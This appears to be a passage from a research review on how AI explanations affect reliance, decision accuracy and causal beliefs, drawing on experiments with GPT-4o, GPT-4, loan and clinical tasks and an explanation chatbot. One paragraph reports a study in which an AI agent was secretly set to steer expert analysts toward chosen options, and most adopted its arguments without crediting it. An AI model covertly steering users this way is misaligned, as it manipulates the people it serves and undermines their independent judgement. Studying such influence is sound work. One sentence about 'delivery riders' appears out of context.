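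All participants saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. One group saw only this, while three others also read GPT-4o's explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations appeared word by word to encourage people to read them. After six practice cases, each participant judged 20 people and learned after every decision whether it was correct. GPT-4o's predictions were correct for 67% to 69% of the pupils and 72% to 76% of the incomes.

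Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44). Reliance did differ (p = .03), but it did not rise with persuasiveness as predicted. People followed GPT-4o significantly more often when its predictions came with a few sentences of neutral explanation than when they came alone (p = .03). The increase with somewhat persuasive explanations was not significant, and reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

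A further, unplanned analysis separated right predictions from wrong ones. People followed right predictions more often, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But explanations increased overreliance in the strict sense, raising acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones.

The formula shows how this can happen without a detectable change in accuracy. If GPT-4o is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people 5 points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong, accuracy rises by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. For accuracy not to change at all, acceptance of wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones.

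The study also included few wrong predictions. Each participant saw about 6, so each of the four groups made roughly 480 decisions about them. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a rise in acceptance from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 decisions per group, even if every decision comes from a different person. The finding about wrong advice therefore needs a larger study.

The same caution applies to the number of people who were more accurate than GPT-4o. It was 24 of 80 with predictions alone and 25 of 80 with neutral explanations, compared with 18 and 19 with the two persuasive styles. Persuasive explanations may have made people less likely to outperform the model, but the difference was not significant.

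### Narratives and justified overrides

A press report by Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes research in which written explanations discouraged people from correcting an AI's mistakes. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues first presented the experiment in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025). It took place at MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. Participants decided which of 48 real entries to a health equity competition should go on to the next round.

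GPT-4 assessed each entry on five criteria. Regular screeners regarded three of these as objective, such as whether the project had at least a prototype, and two as subjective, such as whether the entry was good enough for an outside reviewer to spend time on. Each participant worked under two of three conditions, in random order:

- no AI recommendation
- GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the entry
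- the same recommendation with a written rationale for each criterion

A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each entry. The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's. In the first column, people hadn't seen its recommendation, so those figures show how often they would have agreed anyway.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and narrative |
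| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

GPT-4's recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 percentage points. Adding a narrative raised it by only 2 more points overall, and by about 5 when GPT-4 recommended rejection. On subjective criteria, such as whether an entry is good enough, people followed GPT-4's advice 12 points more often with a narrative. The narrative made no significant difference on objective criteria, such as whether a prototype exists, which makes sense because screeners can look those up. The results were similar for experts and non-experts.

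None of these figures shows that people accepted *wrong* advice. To test that, the team used a panel of four experts as the standard of quality, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. In the revised paper, which Wright quotes, bare recommendations improved decisions but narratives did not, even though people followed the narratives more. Narratives "substantially" increased the number of entries that people rejected but the panel would have advanced. Lane and colleagues call a correct rejection of bad advice a "productive override" and conclude that narratives suppress these overrides by replacing independent checking.

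The evidence on decision quality is less settled than the evidence on agreement. In a conference version of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), AI recommendations led to better screening than no help, with or without a narrative. In the revised version, only recommendations without a narrative did. In both versions, adding a narrative brought no improvement. Neither Wright nor Okoone gives a figure for the extra wrong rejections. Okoone adds that narratives also reduced the opposite error, advancing entries that the panel would have rejected, so people may have become stricter without becoming worse judges overall.

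The team set GPT-4's pass mark so that it would reject more than half the entries, as MIT Solve usually does, and it rejected 28 of the 48. When an adviser is this strict, anything that makes people more likely to follow its advice will produce more wrong rejections, while the same effect with a lenient adviser would let too many weak entries through. Because the wrong rejections must be among those 28 entries, a few unusually convincing rationales could have had a large effect on the result.

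Wright also wrongly describes all 228 participants as experienced evaluators. Of these, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates.

Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that explanations sometimes did more harm than good in a study where primary care doctors and lay people judged images of skin lesions.

### When explanations improve decisions

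Cau and Spano found a more favourable result. Their 288 participants decided whether to approve each of eight loan applications under one of six conditions: no AI, a prediction alone, or a prediction with similar cases, feature scores, a rule or a counterfactual. Feature scores did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of AI help. Counterfactuals improved accuracy overall, although participants found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also made people more likely to follow it and reduced their mental effort.

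It is good for people to follow the AI more often when it is right, so the increase in acceptance among the delivery riders could have been a good thing if the fines were fair. Cau and Spano present the gain in accuracy as a finding in their abstract, but as a potential improvement in their list of contributions.

A counterfactual could help with this task without causing false beliefs. If a tiny change in income would reverse the prediction, the applicant is close to the model's threshold, and a sensible loan officer will treat the prediction as less certain. But the AI's stated confidence gives similar information more directly, and high stated confidence also significantly increased reliance.

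In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. A marked route through a large maze is easy to check, for example, because a false route has to cross a wall somewhere. People also accepted less wrong advice when correct answers earned them more money.

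In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos said she was not surprised that people in an earlier reading experiment simply accepted the AI's decision. They could check it by reading the passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation, and both were equally hard.

This account fits several of the other results. Screeners at MIT Solve had little time and, for the subjective criteria, nothing to check a narrative against. A SHAP chart for a loan applicant has the same weakness, because the chart doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. Pafla and colleagues cite a review that found only nine suitable experiments among hundreds of papers, with no significant benefit from adding explanations to AI advice. The account also explains why explanations can look useless on average, since their effects would roughly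 cancel if they help in some tasks and hurt in others.

According to Pafla and colleagues, Katelyn Morrison and colleagues found that causal explanations written by people can reduce overreliance on AI and improve decisions, even though such explanations are sometimes wrong.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because they think they understand the model that produced it. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, studied employees at a fashion company who decided how many products to send to each shop. When uncertainty was high, employees accepted more recommendations from a model they couldn't interpret than from a similarly good one they could, and they made better decisions with it. The researchers concluded from interviews that employees had overruled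 the interpretable model because they overestimated how well they understood it, which the researchers call *overconfident troubleshooting*.

### Whether a causal story is the route to the error

None of these experiments shows that people accept wrong advice *because* they have formed a false belief about causes. Pafla and colleagues measured performance, trust, satisfaction, helpfulness and effort. Cau and Spano measured accuracy, reliance, mental effort and which parts of the screen mattered to people. Marusich and colleagues used a questionnaire about strategies, persuasiveness and attitudes to AI. These measures would not reveal what a participant believed makes pupils pass.

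Lane and colleagues come closest to testing narrative bias. In their analysis, people agreed with GPT-4 more when its narratives were persuasive and its assessments on different criteria were consistent. The researchers suggest that people use coherence as a shortcut for deciding what to accept. But they didn't assign coherence at random, and the worst entries may have been the easiest to write a consistent rejection for. The narratives were also arguments about whether an entry met a standard, such as "This project has no prototype" as a reason to reject it, rather than claims about cause and effect.

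The tasks are a bigger obstacle than the questionnaires. Most ask people to predict or judge something, and a false causal belief often doesn't make their answers worse. In the office where senior staff keep plants, someone who believes that plants raise pay will predict a higher salary for a plant owner. So will someone who knows that plant owners earn more because they tend to be senior, and both will use the AI's prediction equally well. The false belief does harm when Tom asks whether to buy a plant to raise his pay, because someone who holds it will wrongly tell him yes.

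A causal reading can also lead people to reject correct advice. The infection model subtracts exercise from a blood marker and is always right. A doctor might read the minus sign as a claim that exercise protects against infection, know that claim is false, and overrule the correct score. An experiment that measured only how often people accept wrong advice would not detect this mistake.

Asking people to explain their decisions is a partial solution. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) includes participants' written reasons for following or rejecting a decision aid about houses. Some rejected the aid's prediction because they thought its evidence didn't match the facts about the house. In other cases, many followed the evidence to a wrong decision. These comments show more about what people paid attention to than about what they thought the causes were. Someone who writes that construction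 quality is important may believe that better construction raises a house's price, or only that expensive houses tend to be well built.

People's stated reasons may also come from the AI. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin studied 50 analysts with experience in causal inference who used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional farm programme. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the researchers secretly had the agent favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random, in each of four decisions about method. The analysts picked the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% credited the AI.

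The 86% shows that people can adopt a decision and the reason for it together, but it doesn't count as overreliance because both options were reasonable. If a loan officer accepts a bad recommendation and then gives a causal explanation, the causal belief may have led to the decision, or the officer may have picked up both from the same text.

### Measuring belief and reliance in the same people

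A better experiment would measure causal beliefs and reliance in the same people, and include decisions that a false causal belief could change. The infection example would work well because the causes are known. For each patient, participants would see the AI's estimate of the infection's severity and, separately, its recommendation to give or withhold a drug that lowers the blood marker. Typing errors in patients' records would make some of the estimates wrong. Any recommendation to give the drug would be wrong because the marker doesn't cause the illness.

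The first of four groups of participants would see only the AI's advice. The second would also see SHAP scores, the third would see the advice with the same scores in plain sentences, and the fourth would see the advice with a narrative that adds a causal link from the marker to the infection. Comparing the third and fourth groups would separate the effect of the causal link from the effect of reading prose.

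The researchers would then ask a direct question about causes. If two patients are alike, and one takes a drug that lowers the marker and does nothing else, will that patient's infection be milder, worse or the same? Some participants should answer before making any decisions and others afterwards, because the question itself might make people think more carefully.

Explanations should increase acceptance of both the mistyped estimates and the useless drug if they make the AI seem generally reliable, but should increase acceptance of the drug more than the estimates if they work through a false causal belief. Tešić and Hahn used the same logic by asking separately about expectations and actions, but their fictional AI system never gave Tom advice that people could accept or reject.

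Even a strong correlation between false beliefs and acceptance of the drug wouldn't show that the beliefs caused people to accept it. Some people believe whatever they read and also do whatever a system recommends, so the two would be correlated even if the belief had no influence on the decision. To test for that influence, the researchers would have to change the belief itself. Before seeing any patients, a random half of each group could read about a trial in which the drug lowered the marker but patients stayed just as ill, while the other half read something unrelated of the same length.

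If the narrative increased acceptance of the drug only among people who hadn't read about the trial, the causal belief probably led to the error. But people who read about the trial and answered the question about the two patients correctly might still accept the drug more often after a narrative. The narrative would then be affecting them in some other way, perhaps by saving them the effort of thinking, and teaching them about causes would not be enough to protect them.

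## Whether warnings, fuller explanations or users' own knowledge correct the causal reading

Developers can warn people not to read an explanation causally. Tešić and Hahn tested such a warning in their second experiment, taking the idea from research on health warnings and on correcting misinformation. They randomly assigned 271 people to six groups of about 45. Three groups repeated the conditions of the first experiment (nothing about AI, a prediction of Tom's salary, or the prediction with counterfactuals). The other three did the same but also read a note about correlation and causation.

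### A note about correlation

People who saw counterfactuals read the fullest version of the note. They read that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor can be correlated with higher salary without causing it, and that the explanations also describe correlations. People who saw only a prediction read a version without the part about explanations. People who had read nothing about AI got a general note that correlation does not imply causation. The note had its own page, and a reminder of it appeared before the questions.

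Among people who saw counterfactuals, those who read the note were less willing to recommend that Tom act on the factors (p = .01). The note did not significantly change how well they thought the factors predicted salary (p = .59). A good correction should change the recommendations without changing the predictions, because someone who realises that renting a penthouse won't bring Tom a raise can still regard a penthouse as a sign of high pay.

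The note didn't remove all of the AI system's effect, though. The table compares recommendations from people who saw both the counterfactuals and the note with recommendations from the other five groups.

| Compared with people who saw | p |
| --- | --- |
| Counterfactuals, no note | .01 |
| Prediction only, no note | .63 |
| Prediction only, with note | .63 |
| Nothing about AI, no note | < .001 |
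| Nothing about AI, with note | .002 |

People who read the note with the counterfactuals were about as willing to recommend action as people who had seen only the prediction, but more willing than people who had read nothing about AI. The note therefore removed roughly the increase that the counterfactuals had added, but not the increase from the prediction and the list of factors. It made no significant difference among people who saw only a prediction (p = .39). Tešić and Hahn did not directly test whether the note worked better with counterfactuals than without them. If it did, the reason may be the extra sentence about explanations, which only people shown counterfactuals read.

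The note also casts doubt on every factor without identifying the false causes, and recommendations were lower with it for almost all nine factors. An advanced degree probably does raise pay, so a warning that makes people less likely to recommend degrees as well as office plants corrects one mistake but introduces another. A better measure of success would be whether the warning widens the gap between recommendations for real causes and for false ones.

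The experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. Participants took less than nine minutes on average and answered just after seeing the reminder. A bank's customer might read a warning once and act on the explanation weeks later, or see the same warning on every page and stop reading it.

Nobody in the experiment had to make a real decision either, since Tom was imaginary and a bad recommendation had no consequences. A customer who has just lost a loan, and has only one suggestion for getting it back, may be harder to discourage from acting on it. People may also have taken the note as a hint about which answers the researchers wanted, since it warned them about causes and the next page asked whether Tom should act. The steady ratings of predictive power don't rule this out, because the note gave no hint about how to rate it.

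A warning might work better if it also gave people an alternative explanation. Xuan and colleagues cite research on *refutation texts*, which state a common misconception, explain why it is wrong and supply the correct account. In one of those studies, people revised a misconception more successfully when they got both the refutation and the explanation than when they learned only that they were wrong. Tešić and Hahn's note doesn't explain why plants are correlated with high pay. A full refutation would add that seniority accounts for both, but the developer can't learn this from the model.

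### More explanations on the same screen

Developers can more easily supply further explanations of the model. In the earlier stages of Xuan and colleagues' interviews, nine credit-card applicants had answered many questions about Alex's score that the explanation in front of them couldn't settle. In the later stages, they used a dashboard that showed the SHAP scores, the counterfactual and the ICE curves together, and so contained the answers to all four questions. They went through the questions again and pointed out which display they were using.

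Participants often kept to one display that they found intuitive and used it for several questions. One person ranked the inputs from the ICE curves and, when the SHAP chart seemed to agree, took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. Another decided that the number of loans had raised Alex's score because it was at the peak of its curve, and thought the counterfactual confirmed this because it didn't change the number of loans.

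The case of Tom's colleague, who has both a degree and a plant, shows why such agreement proves little. In the made-up salary model, removing the degree lowers the prediction by 7 and removing the plant lowers it by 5, so the degree ranks first on the ICE curves. It also ranks first on Shapley values if the colleague is compared with someone who has neither. If the comparison is with someone who has only a degree, the plant ranks first on Shapley values, but the ICE curves stay the same. A reader who ranks inputs by the steepness of their curves will often be right by luck, which makes the method seem more reliable.

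When the displays seemed to conflict, people could ignore one of them. One participant said of the SHAP chart that "it doesn't make sense to me what the decrease and increase are for", and used only the ICE curves to judge the inputs' effects and importance.

A chatbot that took questions about a display people had chosen did little better. It responded with whichever explanation suited each question, without pointing out that the original display couldn't have answered that question. One person read about SHAP scores and still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another found it "very confusing" that the inputs ranked differently for one applicant than for all applicants together. Xuan and colleagues conclude that getting the right information doesn't show people what was wrong with their earlier inference. The interviews give examples of how extra explanations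 can fail, but Xuan and colleagues don't report how many of the nine people changed their minds, so we can't tell how often this happens.

Before this study, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) had proposed pairing explanations so that each makes up for what the other lacks, in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*. They argue that a list of everything an explanation leaves out would overwhelm people, and that people who explore freely may never find what they need. In their main example, someone sees that cholesterol contributed most to a predicted risk of heart attack and concludes that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual corrects this by recommending lower blood pressure and more exercise.

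The counterfactual shows only that these changes would lower the *predicted* risk. Because the advice in this example is medically sensible, it is easy to overlook the assumption that they would also lower the patient's actual heart risk. If the example used a blood marker instead of blood pressure, the same pair of explanations would correct a mistake about the model but encourage a mistaken belief about what causes the illness.

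### The Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues responded to the failures in the interviews by designing a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. Suppose someone looks at an ICE curve and asks which input mattered most. The software then goes through four steps:

1. It identifies what the person wants to know, which here is a ranking of the inputs.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide this. To do so, it uses the researchers' descriptions of each type of explanation, which cover its purpose, how it works and its limits.
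3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot gives the reason, which here is that an ICE curve doesn't measure an input's contribution to the current score.
4. It displays an explanation that does answer the question, in this case the SHAP chart, and explains why this one is suitable.

The language model GPT-5.1 interprets the questions and writes the replies, while ordinary code calculates the scores and curves. This prevents GPT-5.1 from inventing the numbers, but it can still choose the wrong tool. It chose the right one for 83 of 100 sampled questions.

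In an online trial, 316 people saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves from a credit model. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the baseline condition, people saw the explanation with a brief description of what it shows. In the *scope disclosure* condition, they could also question a chatbot that carried out only the first three steps. In the third condition, they had the full Navigator.

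All participants looked at two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each one. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answer to four of the questions, and the correct choice for the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Baseline | Scope disclosure | Full Navigator |
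| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP scores, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| SHAP scores, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP scores, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Explaining the limits helped, and adding a suitable explanation helped considerably more. But even with the full Navigator, people still gave unsupported answers to about a third of the unanswerable questions about SHAP scores and two fifths of those about ICE curves.

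The reported totals for SHAP scores don't quite match the other rows. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the totals should be 44.3% in the baseline condition and 71.6% with the full Navigator. The overall gain is still about 27 percentage points, but the gain from adding the second explanation falls from 14.5 points to about 10.

### Whether people learned to answer "cannot tell"

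Someone who picked "cannot tell" every time would get 60% of the questions right and beat both baseline groups. The improvement might therefore mean only that the chatbots made people more cautious. If so, people should have done worse on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" is wrong.

With SHAP scores, the chatbot improved people's accuracy on the answerable questions by about 12 points with scope disclosure and 13 with the full Navigator. With ICE curves, the full Navigator also improved it by 13 points. People had become more selective, as well as more willing to admit that an explanation didn't settle a question.

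The effect of scope disclosure with ICE curves is less clear. Calculated from the totals, people's accuracy on the answerable questions was about 76% in the baseline condition, 72% with scope disclosure and 89% with the full Navigator. A drop to 72% would suggest that learning only about the limits made some people too cautious. But Xuan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two chatbots on these questions. That is surprising if the gap was 17 points, so one of the ICE figures may also be wrong.

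People could also have learned a simple rule, such as "a SHAP chart can't show what happens if I change something", without understanding the reason. The instructions made this easier by telling people, before they used a chatbot, that their goal was to find out what the explanation could and couldn't provide. The suggested questions also closely resembled some in the test. The baseline groups saw neither and spent about 10 minutes on the study, compared with about 16 for the chatbot groups. The fairest comparison is between the two chatbot conditions, since both had these advantages, and it favours the full Navigator.

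Such a rule would still be useful to someone who regularly sees the same chart. But the test came right after the practice, so it doesn't show whether people would remember the rule a month later.

All ten questions were about the AI system's score, so people could get them all right and still hold false beliefs about causes in the world. A Navigator for Tom's salary model might even make those beliefs more likely. If Tom looked at a SHAP chart and asked what would happen if he got a plant, the chatbot would explain that the chart can't show this and give him an ICE curve or a counterfactual. He would learn, correctly, that a plant raises his predicted salary. Tešić and Hahn found that people who read such statements were more willing to recommend the plant.

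The researchers could add another limit to the descriptions the software uses: no explanation of the model shows what would change Tom's actual pay. The chatbot could then tell Tom about this limit, which is the third step, but it would have no suitable explanation to offer him for the fourth. In the trial, people who were told an explanation's scope but given no further explanation were wrong on about half of the unanswerable questions about SHAP scores and two thirds of those about ICE curves. To help Tom more, the software would need a causal graph of his office.

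### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

People who already know a subject might not need this help. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared two simulated apps. One, adapted from Warren and colleagues' experiment, classified people as over or under the alcohol limit for driving. The other classified chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle. It used the same cases and numbers but renamed the features, so that units of alcohol became pH and a full stomach became a technical rating. Any difference in the results therefore had to come from what people associated with the names.

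Across four experiments, 720 people rated the explanations for 16 of an app's decisions and then judged 16 new cases without its help. Two experiments used apps that were always right. In the other two, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking fewer units would have put someone over the limit. People either predicted the app's decision or decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. The table shows how often their answers matched the app's; guessing would give 50%.

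| App and task | Alcohol | Chemicals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, predict the app's decision | 66% | 56% |
| Right, make own decision | 63% | 57% |
| Wrong, predict the app's decision | 42% | 52% |
| Wrong, make own decision | 43% | 53% |

The alcohol app in the last two rows was always wrong, so participants were right whenever they disagreed with it. Their own decisions were correct 57% of the time, even though they had seen 16 explanations implying that drinking less makes people drunker. Participants also found reversed explanations much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals. Knowing how alcohol affects the body protected them from believing the reversed relationship.

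The same knowledge made them worse at understanding the app. In the prediction task, the correct answer was whatever the app would decide, even if that decision made no sense. After 16 reversed decisions in a row, people still expected sensible ones and did worse than chance. Celar and Byrne suggest that people assume an AI system is both trying and able to be right. That assumption would mislead someone whose job is to catch the system's mistakes. People were also more confident about alcohol than about chemicals, even when their predictions about alcohol were worse.

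People knew little about the chemicals that they could check the explanations against. They rated the reversed explanations as more helpful than people in the alcohol groups did, but agreed with the app only slightly more often than chance. This supports Tešić and Hahn's suspicion that explanations are more misleading on unfamiliar subjects, but only weakly, because people who found the explanations helpful had apparently learned almost nothing from them.

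The wording of the explanation mattered less than the subject. When the apps were right, people's decisions matched the apps' decisions more often after counterfactuals than after "because" explanations. When the apps were wrong, neither form had an advantage.

Two features of the study's design made it easy for participants to trust their own knowledge over the app. The app was wrong every time, which made it easier to distrust than one that is wrong occasionally, and Celar and Byrne acknowledge that no such app would reach the market. The reversed explanations also contradicted facts that almost everyone knows, whereas the claim that expensive clothes lead to higher pay doesn't contradict anything most people know.

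### Low blood pressure and sepsis

Doctors know far more about illness than most people know about alcohol, but that knowledge also lets them think of more reasons. In CHAI's sepsis example, the clinician sees low blood pressure as the leading factor and concludes that sepsis has lowered it, which calls for urgent treatment. The story is medically sound and may be true, but bleeding or a drug may instead have lowered the patient's blood pressure.

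A doctor could tell a similar story about many other signs. One long-used set of criteria for suspecting sepsis includes both high and low temperature, and both high and low white-cell counts. If the tool highlights temperature, a doctor can find a reason for it whether the patient's temperature is high or low.

Suppose a doctor wonders whether a model relies on signs of the illness or on something else, and then finds that its explanation makes medical sense. How much this should count is a matter of probability:

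new odds = old odds × P(makes sense | relies on the illness) / P(makes sense | relies on something else)

The more explanations a doctor can make sense of, the less a sensible one shows about what the model relies on. If a model reading X-rays relies on the illness, the area highlighted on a heat map might make sense to a doctor 9 times out of 10. If it relies on a metal marker in the corner, the area might make sense only 1 time in 10. A map that makes sense then multiplies by 9 the odds that the model relies on the illness rather than the marker. But if the alternative is a chest tube, which lies where the doctor would look anyway, the area might also make sense 9 times out of 10. The odds then stay the same, and the doctor should be no more confident than before.

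CHAI notes that healthcare practitioners are used to nuance, and is fairly optimistic that they will judge for themselves how useful explanations are once they understand the danger. It is reasonable to hope that expertise combined with a warning will be enough, since Tešić and Hahn's note partly worked on lay people, but this needs testing on clinicians.

### Evidence from clinicians and other experts

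Recent studies of clinicians mostly measure whether they follow an AI's advice or like its explanations, rather than what they believe about causes. Experience seems to make people more independent of the AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a study in which lay people who saw explanations showed more *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. It also concludes from earlier research that almost every type of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

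Users who rely less on an AI don't necessarily make better judgements, though. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis 66% of the time, junior residents 80% and senior residents 84%. But the AI was usually right. Clinicians were correct in 96% of the cases in which they accepted its diagnosis and 32% of those in which they rejected it. Even the professors were correct in only 11 of the 26 cases in which they rejected it.

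Explanations can also fail to help experts notice a model's faults. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop combines the effects of the biased advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations did any harm. The study suggests, though, that clinicians may not spot a bad model even when they can see what it relies on.

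Other results are more encouraging. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In two studies, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. This suggests that clinicians can sometimes use an explanation to catch a mistake, but leaves open which mistakes they can catch.

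*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study of insulin doses, comes close to answering this question. The researchers created faulty explanations for ten cases by shuffling the scores among the patient's features, and experts checked that none matched a plausible but rare clinical situation. Doctors chose a dose unaided, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with a faulty explanation as well, without knowing that it was faulty. The experts' check makes this a clean test of whether doctors believe anything the software shows them, but it excludes the faulty explanations that a knowledgeable doctor would be most likely to believe.

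Studies that ask experts for their opinions have the opposite problem, because plausible explanations get high ratings. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that written reports based on SHAP scores increased their trust in a model that classifies heartbeats, and 11 found the explanation of a normal beat plausible. Reports that sounded medically plausible would have earned these ratings whether or not they described what the model was doing.

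*Prescribing a dose of transparency* asked heart-care professionals about an early-warning system for chronic heart failure. They liked SHAP scores best but wanted counterfactuals available for complicated cases. The paper cautions that deriving treatment steps from counterfactuals requires clinically meaningful limits and careful interpretation. A causal reading would do the most damage when choosing treatment, but the study covered preferences, so it can't show whether professionals would avoid that reading.

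Knowing the tools doesn't fully protect machine learning experts either. Xuan and colleagues cite research from 2020 that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists. A data scientist may know how software computes a SHAP score but not whether the blood marker causes the infection, while a doctor may know about the marker but not how to read the score. Avoiding a false conclusion about treatment takes both kinds of knowledge, and in a hospital different people usually have them.

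### When knowledge corrects a story

Users' own knowledge corrects a causal reading when it includes a fact that contradicts that reading. Doctors learn in training that paracetamol lowers a fever without curing the infection behind it. If a sepsis model gives a high temperature a large score, they won't expect the patient to recover just because paracetamol has lowered the temperature and the score.

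When experts know only how something *could* be a cause, their knowledge can make a false causal story more convincing. In the 1980s, doctors expected drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats after a heart attack to save lives, because they knew that patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die and that a disturbed rhythm can stop the heart. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that the drugs did suppress the extra beats, but that more patients died on them than on a placebo. Lay people would not have had the theory that misled the doctors. The trial did not involve AI, but a model that predicts death after a heart attack could well give extra heartbeats a high score, and its explanation would have fitted what cardiologists then believed.

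Knowing how the data came about also matters. In the pneumonia example, someone who knows only about lungs might invent a biological reason why fewer asthma patients died, when the real reason was the hospital's admission policy. A nurse or a records clerk may therefore be better able to correct some of these stories than a specialist in the disease.

Whether doctors think through a case before or after seeing the explanation probably matters too. If they see the explanation first, they can fit a reason to whatever it highlights. Writing down beforehand which signs should matter for this patient, and in which direction, makes it possible for the explanation to surprise them. Clinicians could try this without new software, though it would take time.

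An experiment could test whether medical knowledge helps people reject false causal explanations in general or only implausible ones. Doctors and lay people would see two kinds of false explanation, one that sounds absurd to a doctor and one that sounds plausible, and then decide whether to treat the highlighted sign. If medical knowledge helps in general, doctors should reject both kinds more often than lay people do. If it mainly helps them recognise what sounds plausible, they should reject the absurd explanations more often but accept the plausible ones at least as often as lay people do, perhaps with more confidence.

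The plausible explanations would have to involve signs that a trial has already shown not to be causes, so that the researchers know the right answer. The doctors would have to be unfamiliar with the trial, because otherwise those who reject the treatment may just remember the result, as any cardiologist today would with extra heartbeats.
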